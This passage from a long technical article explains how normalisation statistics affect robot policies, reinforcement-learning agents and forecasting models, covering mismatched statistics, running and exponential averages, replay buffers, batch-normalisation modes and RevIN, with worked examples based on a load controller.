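The robot's movement therefore depends on the statistics as much as on the network's weights, so anyone who copies the weights also needs the right statistics. OpenTau can save the statistics in the same file as the weights or leave them out, as Tensor Auto's *Source code for opentau.policies.pretrained* shows. Other models keep them in a configuration file, with a separate set for each training dataset.

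In one such file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, three of the seven action dimensions for a dataset called Austin BUDS are constant. Their minimum, maximum and both percentiles are exactly zero. If the dimensions are in the usual order, these three are the rotations of the gripper. A zero range can make a normalised input explode, but for an output the formula above returns zero whatever the network predicts, so a robot that uses these statistics can't rotate its gripper.

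A model trained on several datasets can also use one pooled set of statistics. The pooled variance is the average of the datasets' variances plus the variance of their means. If one half of a load log has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the other half has mean 200 and standard deviation 20, the pooled standard deviation is 52. Averaging the variances alone would give a standard deviation of only 16. Pooled percentiles can't be calculated exactly from each dataset's summary statistics, so Mercat and colleagues store a compressed sketch of each distribution and merge the sketches.

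A single scale may also fit poorly when a model predicts a sequence of future positions relative to the current one, because positions a second ahead vary much more than positions one step ahead. VLA Foundry can therefore compute separate statistics for each step.

### Reusing or recomputing statistics in fine-tuning

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, released the code and weights of its model π0 so that others could fine-tune it (train it further on new data) for their own robots. Anyone who does so has to choose whether to normalise the new data with the original statistics or with new ones computed on that data.

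With the original statistics, each normalised value keeps its meaning, so 0.5 still stands for the same joint speed as in the original training. New statistics spread the new data over the full scale, but the network has to relearn what each value means. Physical Intelligence's *Normalization statistics*, part of the documentation for π0, suggests considering the original statistics if the robot matches one in the original training data, because the actions will then be more like those the model was trained on. This works only if both datasets define the action dimensions in the same way. The documentation recommends trying both options and keeping the one that performs better on the task.

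*π0.5-DROID fine-tuned on the bussing task*, published on Hugging Face by the user oku006, compares reusing the original normalisation statistics with computing new ones. The model, a successor of π0, was trained on 33 recordings of an arm clearing a table. The arm moved about five times more slowly than in DROID, the dataset behind the original statistics, so normalising with those statistics gave the new actions about a fifth of the usual spread. The average error in joint velocity on held-out recordings was still almost the same, at 0.0187 radians per second with the original statistics and 0.0190 with new ones.

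The test used 48 samples from five recordings and never ran the policies on a robot. Park and Levine found that policies with nearly equal errors can differ widely in success, so the test can't show which version would clear a table better.

### Quantiles and standard deviations in E0

The largest reported difference between two fixed scalings comes from *E0* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The E0 robot model divides each action dimension into 2,048 bins and predicts a bin instead of a continuous number. Zhan and colleagues trained it with each scaling of the actions and tested both versions on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

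| Scaling of actions | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean and standard deviation | 13.2 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 90.8 | 95.8 | 84.4 | 66.2 | 84.3 |

Zhan and colleagues attribute the gap to heavy-tailed actions, meaning that a few movements are far larger than the rest. E0 is probably unusually sensitive to this because its bins must cover a bounded interval, while z-scores are unbounded. If the interval is wide enough for the largest movements, ordinary ones share a small fraction of the bins. If it runs only from −1 to 1, about a third of normally distributed z-scores fall outside it.

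Another experiment shows how much E0 depends on fine bins. With percentile scaling, the average success rate was 75.6 per cent with 256 bins and zero with 128. If a scaling crowded most movements into a sixteenth of the 2,048 bins, those movements would have about the same resolution as with 128 bins.

This result covers one model and its action targets, so it is weak evidence about z-scores as inputs. A network that predicts continuous actions has no bins that could go unused, so it could be much less sensitive to how the targets are normalised. Still, the result shows that the choice of normalisation, which many engineers treat as routine, can determine whether a policy works at all.

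### When weights and statistics do not match

A program can load the correct weights with the wrong statistics, for instance those of a similar dataset. The network's outputs look normal, but the robot moves differently. In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) measured the effect by taking the actions from recorded LIBERO demonstrations, normalising them with the right statistics, converting them back with the wrong ones, and replaying them in the simulator. No network was involved, so any failure came from the statistics alone.

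All 28 usable demonstrations from the Goal tasks succeeded with the right statistics, but only two did with the statistics of another LIBERO dataset. On the Spatial tasks, the same substitution reduced success from 26 out of 26 to none. Even a partial mismatch made many demonstrations fail. When Tai moved the statistics from right to wrong in four steps, the number of successful Goal demonstrations went from 28 to 17, 7, 0 and then 2.

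A replayed demonstration can't react when the gripper misses its target. A policy that sees the miss might correct it, so a mismatch could do less harm in normal use than in the replay. But the policy might also make things worse if its corrections have the wrong size or direction, and Tai didn't test this.

The size of the error is easy to calculate before the robot moves. If c marks the correct statistics and w the wrong ones, and the normalised action z runs from 0 to 1, the action shifts by

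Δ = (q₀₁ʷ − q₀₁ᶜ) + z · [(q₉₉ʷ − q₀₁ʷ) − (q₉₉ᶜ − q₀₁ᶜ)]

The first term is an offset and the second is a change of scale. Suppose the correct range for sideways movement is −1 to 1 centimetre and the wrong one is −1 to 3. At z = 0.5, the robot should stay still, but with the wrong range it moves 1 centimetre to the side at every step. Tai proposes checking for the shift before deployment by averaging it over a set of typical actions.

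Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* that mismatched statistics can also change a movement's direction. If the scale triples on the vertical axis and stays the same on a horizontal one, a movement at 45 degrees becomes one at 72 degrees. An offset can even reverse a movement. Suppose vertical movements in one dataset range from −1 to 3 millimetres. An upward movement of 0.5 millimetres is below the midpoint of 1, so normalisation turns it into −0.25. If the program converts that value back with the statistics of a second dataset, which ranges from −2 to 2, the result is a downward movement of 0.5 millimetres. Duan and colleagues show such a reversal with the statistics of two real robot datasets, Bridge and Berkeley-UR5.

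A model's outputs can be converted with statistics that don't match them even when the correct statistics are loaded. If the model was trained on several datasets, each with its own statistics, it may reproduce a pattern of normalised values that it learned from one dataset while the program converts them with the statistics of another.

Duan and colleagues propose separating the direction of a movement from its size. Their program divides each movement by its length, which leaves three components that always lie between −1 and 1 and need no statistics. Only the length still needs scaling, so a wrong scale makes a movement too long or too short but doesn't change its direction. They treat rotations in the same way.

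They compared this representation with ordinary binned actions on four simulated tasks, with 300 trials per policy. When both policies trained on Bridge alone, their success rates were similar, at 40.7 and 40.0 per cent. When four other datasets joined the training data, the success rate rose to 43.3 per cent with the new representation and fell to 33.0 per cent with the ordinary one. This fits the idea that conflicting statistics do harm when datasets mix, but doesn't prove it, because the new representation also makes slow and fast versions of the same movement look more alike. The results also varied by task, and with mixed data the ordinary representation did better at stacking and at placing a spoon.

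When a movement is almost zero, dividing by its length turns sensor noise into an arbitrary direction, which is this method's version of the near-constant problem. Duan and colleagues therefore give such directions less weight in training.

### Statistics for tasks that come later

Choosing the statistics is harder when a robot keeps learning new tasks, because they are first needed before the data for later tasks is available. In *FAN*, Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared five approaches to this problem on real robot arms. They fine-tuned one model on five tasks in succession, mixing in a few recordings from earlier tasks to limit forgetting. They did this for two sets of tasks, one for a single arm and one for two arms, and trained on each set in two different orders.

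The paper's own method, FAN, computes the statistics before the first task and then keeps them fixed. It uses eight recordings of an operator moving the arms through the kinds of motion the robot will probably need. The table gives the average final score over all five tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average change in score on earlier tasks after the robot learned later ones.

| Statistics | Final score | Lowest and highest of four sequences | Change on earlier tasks |
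| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen, from the eight recordings | 95.3 | 92.7 to 98.4 | 0.1 |
| Frozen, from the first task | 77.0 | 45.7 to 97.2 | 0.4 |
| Separate for each task | 62.0 | 42.3 to 78.5 | −6.3 |
| Recomputed at every stage | 59.0 | 32.5 to 73.7 | −22.7 |
| Separate in training, first task's in use | 25.9 | 13.0 to 51.3 | −1.4 |

Recomputing the statistics caused the most forgetting. If the range of a joint grows from ±1 to ±3 degrees between stages, a network output that used to move the joint by 0.5 degrees now moves it by 1.5. The model has to relearn its old tasks at the new scale from the few recordings it still has. In the last row, performance on earlier tasks changed little because the model had barely learned them. It trained with one set of statistics and ran with another, a mismatch much like the one in Tai's replay.

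Statistics frozen from the first task worked very well or badly depending on which task came first. With a single arm, the score was 97.2 when the first task was stacking bowls and 45.7 when it was pressing a button. Pressing a button needs little movement in some joints, which makes those joints a milder case of the near-constant feature. Dividing by their narrow ranges made later movements up to 12 times larger on the normalised scale than under FAN, and up to 35 times larger with two arms.

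A range can also be too wide. When Hong and colleagues stretched FAN's ranges by a factor of 2.5, the final score fell by about 24 points in both sequences they tested. Stretching the ranges gives ordinary movements smaller normalised values, and it makes each prediction error 2.5 times larger when the program converts it back into a movement.

The differences between the methods are large, but they come from one robot platform and one base model, with ten trials per task for each trained model. Hong and colleagues changed the statistics for joint positions and actions together, so the experiment can't separate the effect on inputs from the effect on outputs. Every new task also had new demonstrations. FAN's eight recordings set a scale that gave later movements reasonable values, but the model learned from the demonstrations what to do at those values, and a deployed load controller gets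 no demonstrations when its service doubles in size.

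## Updating the statistics while a policy learns

Fixed statistics require training data, which do not exist when reinforcement learning starts. The agent collects its data by acting, and the data change as it improves. Suppose the load controller learns in a simulator from two features, the load and the number of requests waiting in a queue. Its early actions are almost random, so the queue length has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000. Several hundred episodes later, the controller keeps the queue length near 20. The distribution of the load stays the same throughout, because the controller's actions do not affect the requests users send.

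If the program kept its statistics from the first episodes, queues of 20 and 60 would become −1.98 and −1.94, and the policy could hardly tell them apart. Fixed statistics can also make inputs too large. A robot that keeps falling over early in training has a near-constant speed, so the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it produces a very large input once the robot learns to run. Most reinforcement-learning programs that normalise their inputs therefore use running statistics.

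### Running mean and variance

A program does not have to store all past readings to know their mean and variance. Welford's method needs only the count, the current mean and the current variance. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, use it as the first layer of a network for reinforcement learning. For the t-th reading x_t, the program computes

δ = x_t − μ_{t−1}

μ_t = μ_{t−1} + δ / t

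σ²_t = ((t − 1) / t) · (σ²_{t−1} + δ² / t)

where δ is the distance of the new reading from the old mean. The table follows three load readings. The last column gives the z-score of each reading, computed after the update.

| t | Reading | δ | Mean | Variance | z-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | – | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 95 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 120 | 25 | 103.3 | 155.6 | 1.34 |

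The mean and variance in each row are exactly those of the readings so far. A program could instead compute the variance from a running sum and a sum of squares, but when the readings are large compared with their spread, this subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and rounding can make the result badly wrong.

The first few z-scores contain very little information. When the program updates before it normalises, the first reading always becomes 0 and the second always becomes 1 or −1, whether the load has changed by 1 or by 1,000. The t-th z-score can never exceed √(t − 1) in size. This does no harm at the start of training, when the policy has not yet learned anything, but it can ruin a trained policy if its statistics are lost.

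If the readings keep coming from the same distribution, the statistics settle. *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (2026) includes a proof for any stationary series whose long-run averages equal its true ones and whose variance is finite and above zero. The running mean and standard deviation converge to the true values μ and σ, and the error in the z-score of a reading x is at most

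|μ − μ_t| / σ_t + |x − μ| · |1/σ_t − 1/σ|

The second term grows with the distance from the mean, so statistics that are accurate enough for ordinary readings can still distort extreme ones. Suppose the mean is 100 and the program estimates a standard deviation of 9 instead of 10. A load of 110 then becomes 1.1 instead of 1, but a load of 200 becomes 11.1 instead of 10. The proof does not cover the period when the policy is still improving, because the policy's inputs are not stationary then.

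### Exponential averages

A plain running average gives every reading the same weight, so it responds more and more slowly as training goes on. An exponential average gives each new reading a fixed weight of 1 − β:

m ← βm + (1 − β)x

s ← βs + (1 − β)x²

The mean is m and the variance is s − m². Both averages start at zero, which makes the early values much too small. Liu and colleagues correct for this by dividing m and s by 1 − β^k after k updates. With β = 0.9, the three load readings give

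- after 90: m = 9, corrected to 9 / 0.1 = 90
- after 100: m = 18.1, corrected to 18.1 / 0.19 = 95.3
- after 120: m = 28.29, corrected to 28.29 / 0.271 = 104.4

The last value is slightly above the plain mean of 103.3 because recent readings weigh more.

The two averages respond very differently to a jump. Suppose the controller has received 10,000 readings with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load then moves to a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. The table gives the expected statistics, with β = 0.999 for the exponential average.

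| Readings since the jump | Plain average: mean and deviation | z-score of 200 | Exponential average: mean and deviation | z-score of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 101 and 14 | 7.0 | 110 and 31 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 109 and 31 | 2.9 | 163 and 51 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 150 and 52 | 0.95 | 200 and 20 | 0.0 |

In both cases the z-score falls quickly at first, mainly because the jump inflates the standard deviation. The inflated standard deviation also squeezes ordinary readings together. After 1,000 readings, normalising with the exponential average puts loads of 190 and 210 only 0.4 apart, whereas the new regime's own standard deviation would put them 1 apart.

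Liu and colleagues designed their shift-adaptive method for agents whose behaviour keeps changing. It computes the mean and mean square of each feature over a whole episode and uses these to update the exponential averages. It leaves out episodes with abnormally low returns compared with recent ones, on the grounds that these probably result from unlucky exploration. Finally, it clips the normalised inputs.

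### When to update and when to freeze

Every update of the statistics changes the policy, even if its weights stay the same. If the mean moves from 100 to 110 and the standard deviation from 10 to 12, the normalised value of a load of 120 falls from 2 to 0.83, so the action changes.

A program could cancel this effect in the network's first layer. If the statistics change from μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, it would multiply each weight w by σ′/σ and add w(μ′ − μ)/σ to the unit's constant. *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* describes PopArt, an established method that makes a similar correction to a network's outputs. For inputs, however, the correction would preserve the action at every raw reading, including those outside the training range, so the new statistics would no longer bring such readings back into range. Most programs let the network readjust as it trains.

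Implementations differ in how often they update the statistics. Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement-learning environments, provides a normalisation wrapper, which is code that sits between the environment and the agent. By default, the wrapper updates the statistics at every step and every reset. Liu and colleagues update them after each episode.

In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) trained a real motor-driven cart to swing up a pole and balance it. They recomputed the statistics every ten episodes for the first half of training and then froze them. Recomputing the statistics after every episode instead, or freezing them after episode 50, had no significant effect on the speed or stability of learning or on the final policies. They conclude that the network adapts to the changed scaling as it trains between episodes.

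This is fairly weak evidence that timing is unimportant in general. Lange and colleagues describe only one experiment for each alternative schedule, and the inputs from a cart on a short track have narrow physical limits. They also report no run without normalisation, so the result concerns only how often to recompute the statistics, not whether to normalise.

Late in training, a plain running average barely moves. After 120 episodes of 400 steps, or 48,000 readings, a reading ten standard deviations from the mean shifts the mean by only 0.0002 standard deviations. An exponential average with β = 0.999 would shift by 0.01 standard deviations, and it would be just as sensitive after a million readings. The timing of a freeze therefore matters more for an exponential average, since the frozen values may reflect an unusual last few episodes.

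### Raw or normalised data in the replay buffer

Many algorithms reuse old experience. SAC (soft actor-critic), for example, keeps past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. The program can store the observations raw or normalised, but storing them normalised causes problems.

Suppose the controller receives a load of 120 early in training, when the running mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 10. The program stores this load in the buffer as 2. Later, when the mean is 150 and the standard deviation is 50, it stores the same load as −0.6. A load of 250 is now stored as 2, the same value the program first stored for 120. The network has to learn a single response to the value 2, though the two loads may need very different actions. Collecting more data does not resolve the conflict as long as the old entries remain.

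The remedy is to store raw observations and normalise each sample with the current statistics when the program draws it. All samples in a training step then share one scale, and the extra work is one subtraction and one division per feature. Storing raw data also lets an engineer change the normalisation later, provided that someone has recorded the units. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording them before any normalisation.

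Lee and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to wrappers that normalise observations as they arrive, and they list Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of algorithms, among the frameworks that use them. But that library may avoid the problem. According to a user's bug report, Lightrun's *[Bug] VecNormalize fails on SAC/TD3*, its SAC and TD3 programs keep unnormalised observations in the buffer even when the wrapper is active. An engineer should check what a particular version stores.

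### How much running statistics help

Lee and colleagues tested several ways of normalising observations when training SAC on simulated humanoids and dogs, using five random seeds for each. All versions used the SimBa network, which also contains layer normalisation.

Of the methods an engineer could use from the start, running statistics with raw storage performed best. The wrapper that stores normalised observations helped somewhat, but less. Statistics frozen after the first 5,000 steps did slightly worse than running ones. Applying layer normalisation or batch normalisation to the observations helped little or not at all.

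The only alternative that matched the running statistics used fixed statistics computed beforehand from expert data. This suggests that the benefit comes from a scale that suits the states a good policy visits, rather than from continual updating itself. Running statistics provide that scale without expert data.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues had already recommended normalising inputs in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, mostly with variants of PPO. They varied more than 50 design choices in groups, choosing settings at random within each group, and compared the scores each setting reached in good combinations. Input normalisation was crucial for good performance on every robot except the one-legged Hopper. They found little evidence that clipping normalised observations helped, but thought it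 might be worthwhile where a simulator can produce extremely large values.

Newer results show a much more uneven benefit. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of an agent with a replay buffer: one without normalisation, one with plain running statistics, and one with their shift-adaptive method. The table gives average final scores over five seeds, with the agent's extra prediction tasks switched off. The first five rows are newer versions of the robots from the 2020 study, and the last three come from a second benchmark with a maximum score of 1,000.

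| Task | No normalisation | Plain running statistics | Shift-adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid | 4,977 | 9,658 | 9,258 |
| Ant | 6,716 | 7,248 | 6,745 |
| HalfCheetah | 16,233 | 16,374 | 16,597 |
| Walker2d | 5,460 | 5,515 | 4,653 |
| Hopper | 1,959 | 1,697 | 1,700 |
| Dog, standing | 246 | 920 | 905 |
| Dog, walking | 92 | 776 | 792 |
| Pendulum, swing-up | 841 | 205 | 557 |

Plain running statistics nearly doubled the score on Humanoid and made the dog tasks learnable, but changed the score on Walker2d by only 1 per cent. This fits the explanation that normalisation helps most where a few inputs have much larger ranges than the rest. Liu and colleagues link such inputs to the error of a network that predicts raw observations. That error was 139 on Humanoid and below 0.2 on the other four robots in the first benchmark.

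On the pendulum, the score fell from 841 to 205. The 95 per cent interval for the lower score runs from 20 to 516, which suggests some runs never learned the task. When Liu and colleagues also trained the agent to predict the next observation, it scored 870 with plain running statistics, so normalisation alone does not make the pendulum unlearnable.

The studies therefore disagree about Walker2d, where the 2020 study called normalisation crucial. They used different algorithms and different scores. Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged performance over all of training, which rewards fast learning, while Liu and colleagues reported final performance. Normalisation could speed up learning a great deal without changing final performance.

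The shift-adaptive method didn't clearly beat the plain one. Without the prediction tasks, its average was lower on the first benchmark and higher on the second, where its mean over 28 tasks was 744, against 713 for the plain method. With observation prediction, it led on both benchmarks, but 23 points of its 32-point lead on the second (805 against 773) came from one cart-pole task with rare rewards, where it scored 827 against 174. The difference may be small because an agent with a replay buffer also trains on old data, which a plain average over all readings describes quite well.

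These studies tested the policies in the environments they were trained in. They show that running statistics help a policy learn, but they do not measure how well such a policy performs when its inputs shift after training.

### Batch normalisation and its two modes

Batch normalisation applies the same idea to activations inside the network. During training, each layer standardises an activation with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, the group of examples in one training step. In use, a policy often receives one observation at a time, which has no spread, so the layer switches to running statistics collected during training. The same weights can therefore give different outputs for the same input. If an activation is 12 and the batch has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the layer turns it into 1 during training. If the running mean is still 6 and the running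 standard deviation is also 2, the layer turns it into 3 in use.

In ordinary supervised learning this gap is usually tolerable, because the running statistics don't affect the weight updates. *CaRe-BN* (2025), a paper on spiking neural networks, explains why reinforcement learning is more sensitive. The agent uses the running statistics when it acts, so inaccurate statistics worsen both its actions and the data for the next update.

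*Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (Mohamad, Ponzio and Descombes, 2026) traces sudden collapses in PPO to the same gap. PPO keeps each update small by comparing an action's new probability with the one it had when the agent collected the data. Once the ratio of the two leaves a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops rewarding further change in that direction. With batch normalisation, the old probability is computed in evaluation mode and the new one in training mode.

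Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 in evaluation mode, and the same weights give it 0.4 in training mode. The ratio is then 0.8 before any learning. Training can raise the training-mode probability to 0.6 before the ratio reaches the limit of 1.2. If the gap between the modes stays at 0.1, the agent will take the action with probability 0.7, an increase of 40 per cent, when PPO's limit is meant to allow at most 20.

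In experiments by Mohamad and colleagues, the gap between training and evaluation modes grew as the reward rose, and then the reward collapsed. An improving policy reaches new states, while the running statistics still partly reflect the old ones. This pattern alone is only a correlation, but two interventions support the explanation that the gap caused the collapse. Training became stable when the researchers kept the layers in evaluation mode throughout, using statistics from a large set of photographs. It also became stable when they used evaluation mode for only the last part of each round of training, so that the policy that collects data is also the one that PPO limits.

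The second remedy helped most where batch normalisation had failed. When the agent had to find a given patch in a large image, ordinary batch normalisation collapsed and the corrected version did best. Batch normalisation struggled mainly on three of 15 video games, and the corrected version scored highest on all three. The two versions scored similarly on most of the others. Mohamad and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the training time between the modes and reported the better one for each task, using three seeds. This selection somewhat favours their method.

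Running input statistics can cause a milder form of this error. If a program collects data with one set of statistics and renormalises it with a newer set before a PPO update, the probability ratios no longer start at 1. Keeping the statistics fixed from the start of data collection to the end of the update avoids this.

In algorithms with a replay buffer, batch normalisation can fail in another way. An actor-critic algorithm trains two networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to. The critic learns from actions in the buffer. The actor then generates its own current actions and learns to favour those for which the critic estimates high reward.

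Wang, Sudun and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms*, found that the critic has to be in evaluation mode when it scores the actor's proposed actions. The table gives the average final reward with the critic in training mode and in evaluation mode. The first three tasks use camera images, and the fourth uses an older algorithm.

| Task | Critic in training mode | Critic in evaluation mode |
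| --- | --- | --- |
| One-legged robot, hopping | 77 | 279 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 117 | 642 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 134 | 891 |
| Pendulum | −727 | −394 |

Suppose a layer normalises the action directly. The actions in the buffer have a mean of 0, while the actor now proposes actions with a mean of 0.8. In training mode, the layer subtracts the mean of the current batch, so a proposed action of 0.8 becomes 0. The critic then rates it as if it were an average old action, because normalisation has removed the difference that should affect its estimate.

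Wang and colleagues found that larger batches and smaller buffers hardly helped, which counts against the simpler explanation that small batches make the statistics noisy. Adding stored actions to the batch did help, even though the program used them only to compute the statistics. With one stored action for every two proposals, training mode did about as well as evaluation mode, or better. In three Atari games, where the algorithm rates every possible action instead of a sample, the two modes performed similarly.

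They found another failure in the target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that many algorithms use to compute training targets. When the program updated the copy's weights but left its normalisation statistics unchanged, training failed. Updating both fixed much of the problem.

### Errors at hand-over

Many programs keep a policy's weights and its normalisation statistics in separate objects, so an engineer can easily save one without the other. Gymnasium's documentation warns that a newly created wrapper does not normalise observations correctly, because the normalisation depends on past observations.

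If the load controller restarts with a new wrapper during an overload, its z-scores start at 0 and stay near it, which hides the overload. If the engineer leaves out the wrapper, the policy receives 200 where it should receive 10. In both cases, the policy's first action after a reset may already differ from its action in training, which distinguishes a loading error from a gradual decline.

A subtler mismatch occurs when the saved weights and statistics come from different points in training. Engineers often keep the weights from the best-scoring episode. If they save the statistics only at the end of training, the statistics may have changed considerably since that episode. A separate test environment with its own wrapper also causes a mismatch unless the program copies the training statistics into it.

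The remaining error is letting the statistics keep updating during evaluation, which Gymnasium's wrapper does unless the engineer switches it off. In the earlier example, a load of 200 has a z-score of 10 at the start of the test and 2.9 after 1,000 readings at the new level. The test then measures a mixture of policies, and the result depends on how long it runs and which tests came before it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against leaking test statistics into evaluation in this way. Updating during evaluation is acceptable only if the deployed program will deliberately keep updating too.

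Gymnasium's wrapper has a setting that freezes the statistics. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* has functions to save and load them, and a setting that controls whether they keep updating. To check the hand-over, an engineer can save a few raw observations and the policy's actions for them, with any randomness switched off. Once loaded elsewhere with its statistics frozen, the policy should produce the same actions from those observations, apart from tiny rounding differences.

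## Normalising each window by its own statistics

A policy's frozen statistics don't follow changes in the data. Window normalisation instead computes a new mean and standard deviation from the latest readings, perhaps the last 50, every time the policy acts. After a change of regime, the normalised inputs soon return to around zero without further training. Most of the evidence about this method comes from forecasting, where the output is a prediction rather than an action.

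### Reversible instance normalisation

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting Against Distribution Shift*, introduced the best-known version, usually called RevIN. A forecasting model reads a window of past readings and predicts the next few. RevIN adds steps before and after the model:

1. Compute the window's mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x.
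2. Subtract the mean from each reading and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Multiply by α and add β, two constants that training learns and all windows share.
4. Run the model f on the result.
5. Undo step 3 and then step 2 on the model's output.

In formulas, the model's input x̃ and the final forecast ŷ are

x̃ = α · (x − μ_x) / σ_x + β

ŷ = σ_x · (f(x̃) − β) / α + μ_x

With α = 1 and β = 0, a load of 105 becomes 0.5 in the load controller's old regime, where a window has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. In the new regime, where the mean is 200 and the standard deviation is 20, a load of 210 also becomes 0.5. If the model then predicts 0.5, the last step turns this into a forecast of 105 in the old regime and 210 in the new one. The model works in the same range in both regimes, and each forecast has the right level.

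A policy can usually use only the first half of this procedure, which normalises the input. The official code, *RevIN*, requires the output to have the same number of features as the input, because it rescales each output using the mean and standard deviation of a matching input. A load forecast has a matching input, but a percentage change in capacity does not, so the policy uses the network's output as its action without rescaling it.

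### Loss of level

Treating loads of 105 and 210 alike is right if capacity has also doubled, but it hides an overload if the data centre's capacity is only 180.

More training data cannot solve this problem. If two windows differ only in level and scale, the network receives identical inputs and must return the same action for both. When trained with squared error, it can at best learn the average of the two right actions, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Berthelier and colleagues give a similar example from forecasting, in which a signal rises until it reaches a ceiling. Two windows of the same shape at different heights have different continuations, but a model that receives only the normalised windows can't distinguish them.

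### The delay after a jump

A window takes time to forget the old regime. Suppose it holds 50 readings when the load jumps from around 100 to around 200. After the first new reading, it contains 49 old readings with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and one reading of 200. The window's mean is 102 and its standard deviation is 17.1, so the new reading becomes

(200 − 102) / 17.1 ≈ 5.7

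The table shows how a load of 200 looks as more new readings arrive. The last column gives the distance between loads of 190 and 210 after normalisation.

| New readings in the window | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised value of 200 | Distance between 190 and 210 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 102 | 17 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 110 | 32 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 120 | 42 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 150 | 52 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
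| 50 | 200 | 20 | 0 | 1.0 |

If normalised values in training mostly lay between −3 and 3, the policy has to extrapolate for about four readings. For the rest of the transition, the inputs are in range, but the inflated standard deviation squeezes ordinary readings together, as it does with running statistics. If the jump has caused an overload, the transition is also useful, because it is the only time the input shows any change.

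A shorter window adapts faster. The limit of √(n − 1) on the z-scores of n readings applies here too, so with ten readings no input can exceed 3. But just after the jump, the window contains nine values near −0.3 and one near 2.9, a combination that training may never have included. The limit also means that jumps of very different sizes can produce similar z-scores. In the window of 50, a first reading of 200 becomes 5.7, and a first reading of 1,000 becomes only 7.0.

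As with other scalings, the standard deviation needs a minimum value, because it can fall close to zero in a quiet period. In the data that Berthelier and colleagues used, long runs of missing values appeared as zeros. They removed the resulting constant windows because these made the normalised values extremely large.

### How much it helps in forecasting

Berthelier and colleagues tested RevIN's parts separately. They trained PatchTST, a transformer for forecasting, on electricity consumption, solar power, road traffic and artificial series. They trained each version at several window and forecast lengths with five random seeds, but used only one seed for the two longest settings on the traffic data. The test data came from later dates and from users or sensors absent from training.

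The table gives the mean squared error when the model reads 168 steps and predicts 24. "Global" means standardising with one mean and one standard deviation computed from the whole training set.

| Data | No normalisation | Global | RevIN, ordinary loss | RevIN, normalised loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Traffic | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |

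The last two columns differ in how training measures errors. The ordinary loss uses the original units, so in the load example an error of one standard deviation adds 100 to the loss in the old regime and 400 in the new one. The normalised loss weights both errors equally. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that this helps the model generalise, and on the electricity data the normalised loss cut the error by more than a third.

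The large improvement on the electricity data does not show only how well RevIN handles drift over time. Global standardisation preserves the differences in scale between small and large consumers, while RevIN removes them along with any drift. For later dates with the same users, the error fell from 20.56 to 4.91, a factor of four instead of forty. This comparison still mixes the two effects, because the study did not test a version with separate fixed statistics for each user.

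On the traffic data, RevIN raised the error by about 12 per cent. DLinear, a simple linear forecasting model, showed the same pattern. With the normalised loss, its error fell from 60.96 to 1.49 on electricity and rose from 10.90 to 12.08 on traffic.

Berthelier and colleagues point out that the traffic data shift little over time or between sensors, and that window normalisation increased the distance between the training and later inputs from 0.32 to 0.92 by their measure. But global standardisation increased it to 1.39 and gave better forecasts. The measure also depends on the units of the data. A likelier explanation for window normalisation's worse forecasts is that the level of traffic helps to predict what comes next, though the study doesn't test this directly.

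The learned constants α and β made practically no difference on any dataset. They add little because the network can already rescale and shift its inputs. They also cannot correct for a steady difference between the window and the period that follows, because RevIN applies them before the model and reverses them afterwards.

Kim and colleagues presented RevIN as a method for "addressing the distribution shift problem". Newer results support the narrower claim that RevIN removes differences in mean and spread, which can help a lot where those differences are large and irrelevant. RevIN does not remove differences in shape or changes in the relation between inputs and outputs.

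### Putting the level back

Over-stationarisation is forecasters' term for the loss of useful information through normalisation. *Non-stationary Transformers* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term and studied the effect on attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each time step. The network computes a score for each pair of steps and converts the scores to weights with a softmax. Dividing the window by its standard deviation shrinks the differences between scores, so a calm series and a volatile one of the same shape get identical weights.

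Their remedy, de-stationary attention, keeps the normalised input but corrects the scores:

weights = softmax((τ · S + Δ) / √d)

S contains the scores from the normalised window, and d is the length of the vectors that the network compares. τ restores the lost scale, and Δ restores a shift that depends on the mean. If the network's earlier layers were linear, τ would equal the window's variance, which is 100 in the load controller's old regime and 400 in the new one. Real layers are not linear, so small additional networks estimate τ and Δ from the raw window and its statistics.

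Liu, Wu and colleagues compared three versions of a transformer on several datasets. The table gives the squared error averaged over four forecast lengths.

| Data | Plain | Normalised | Normalised, with de-stationary attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
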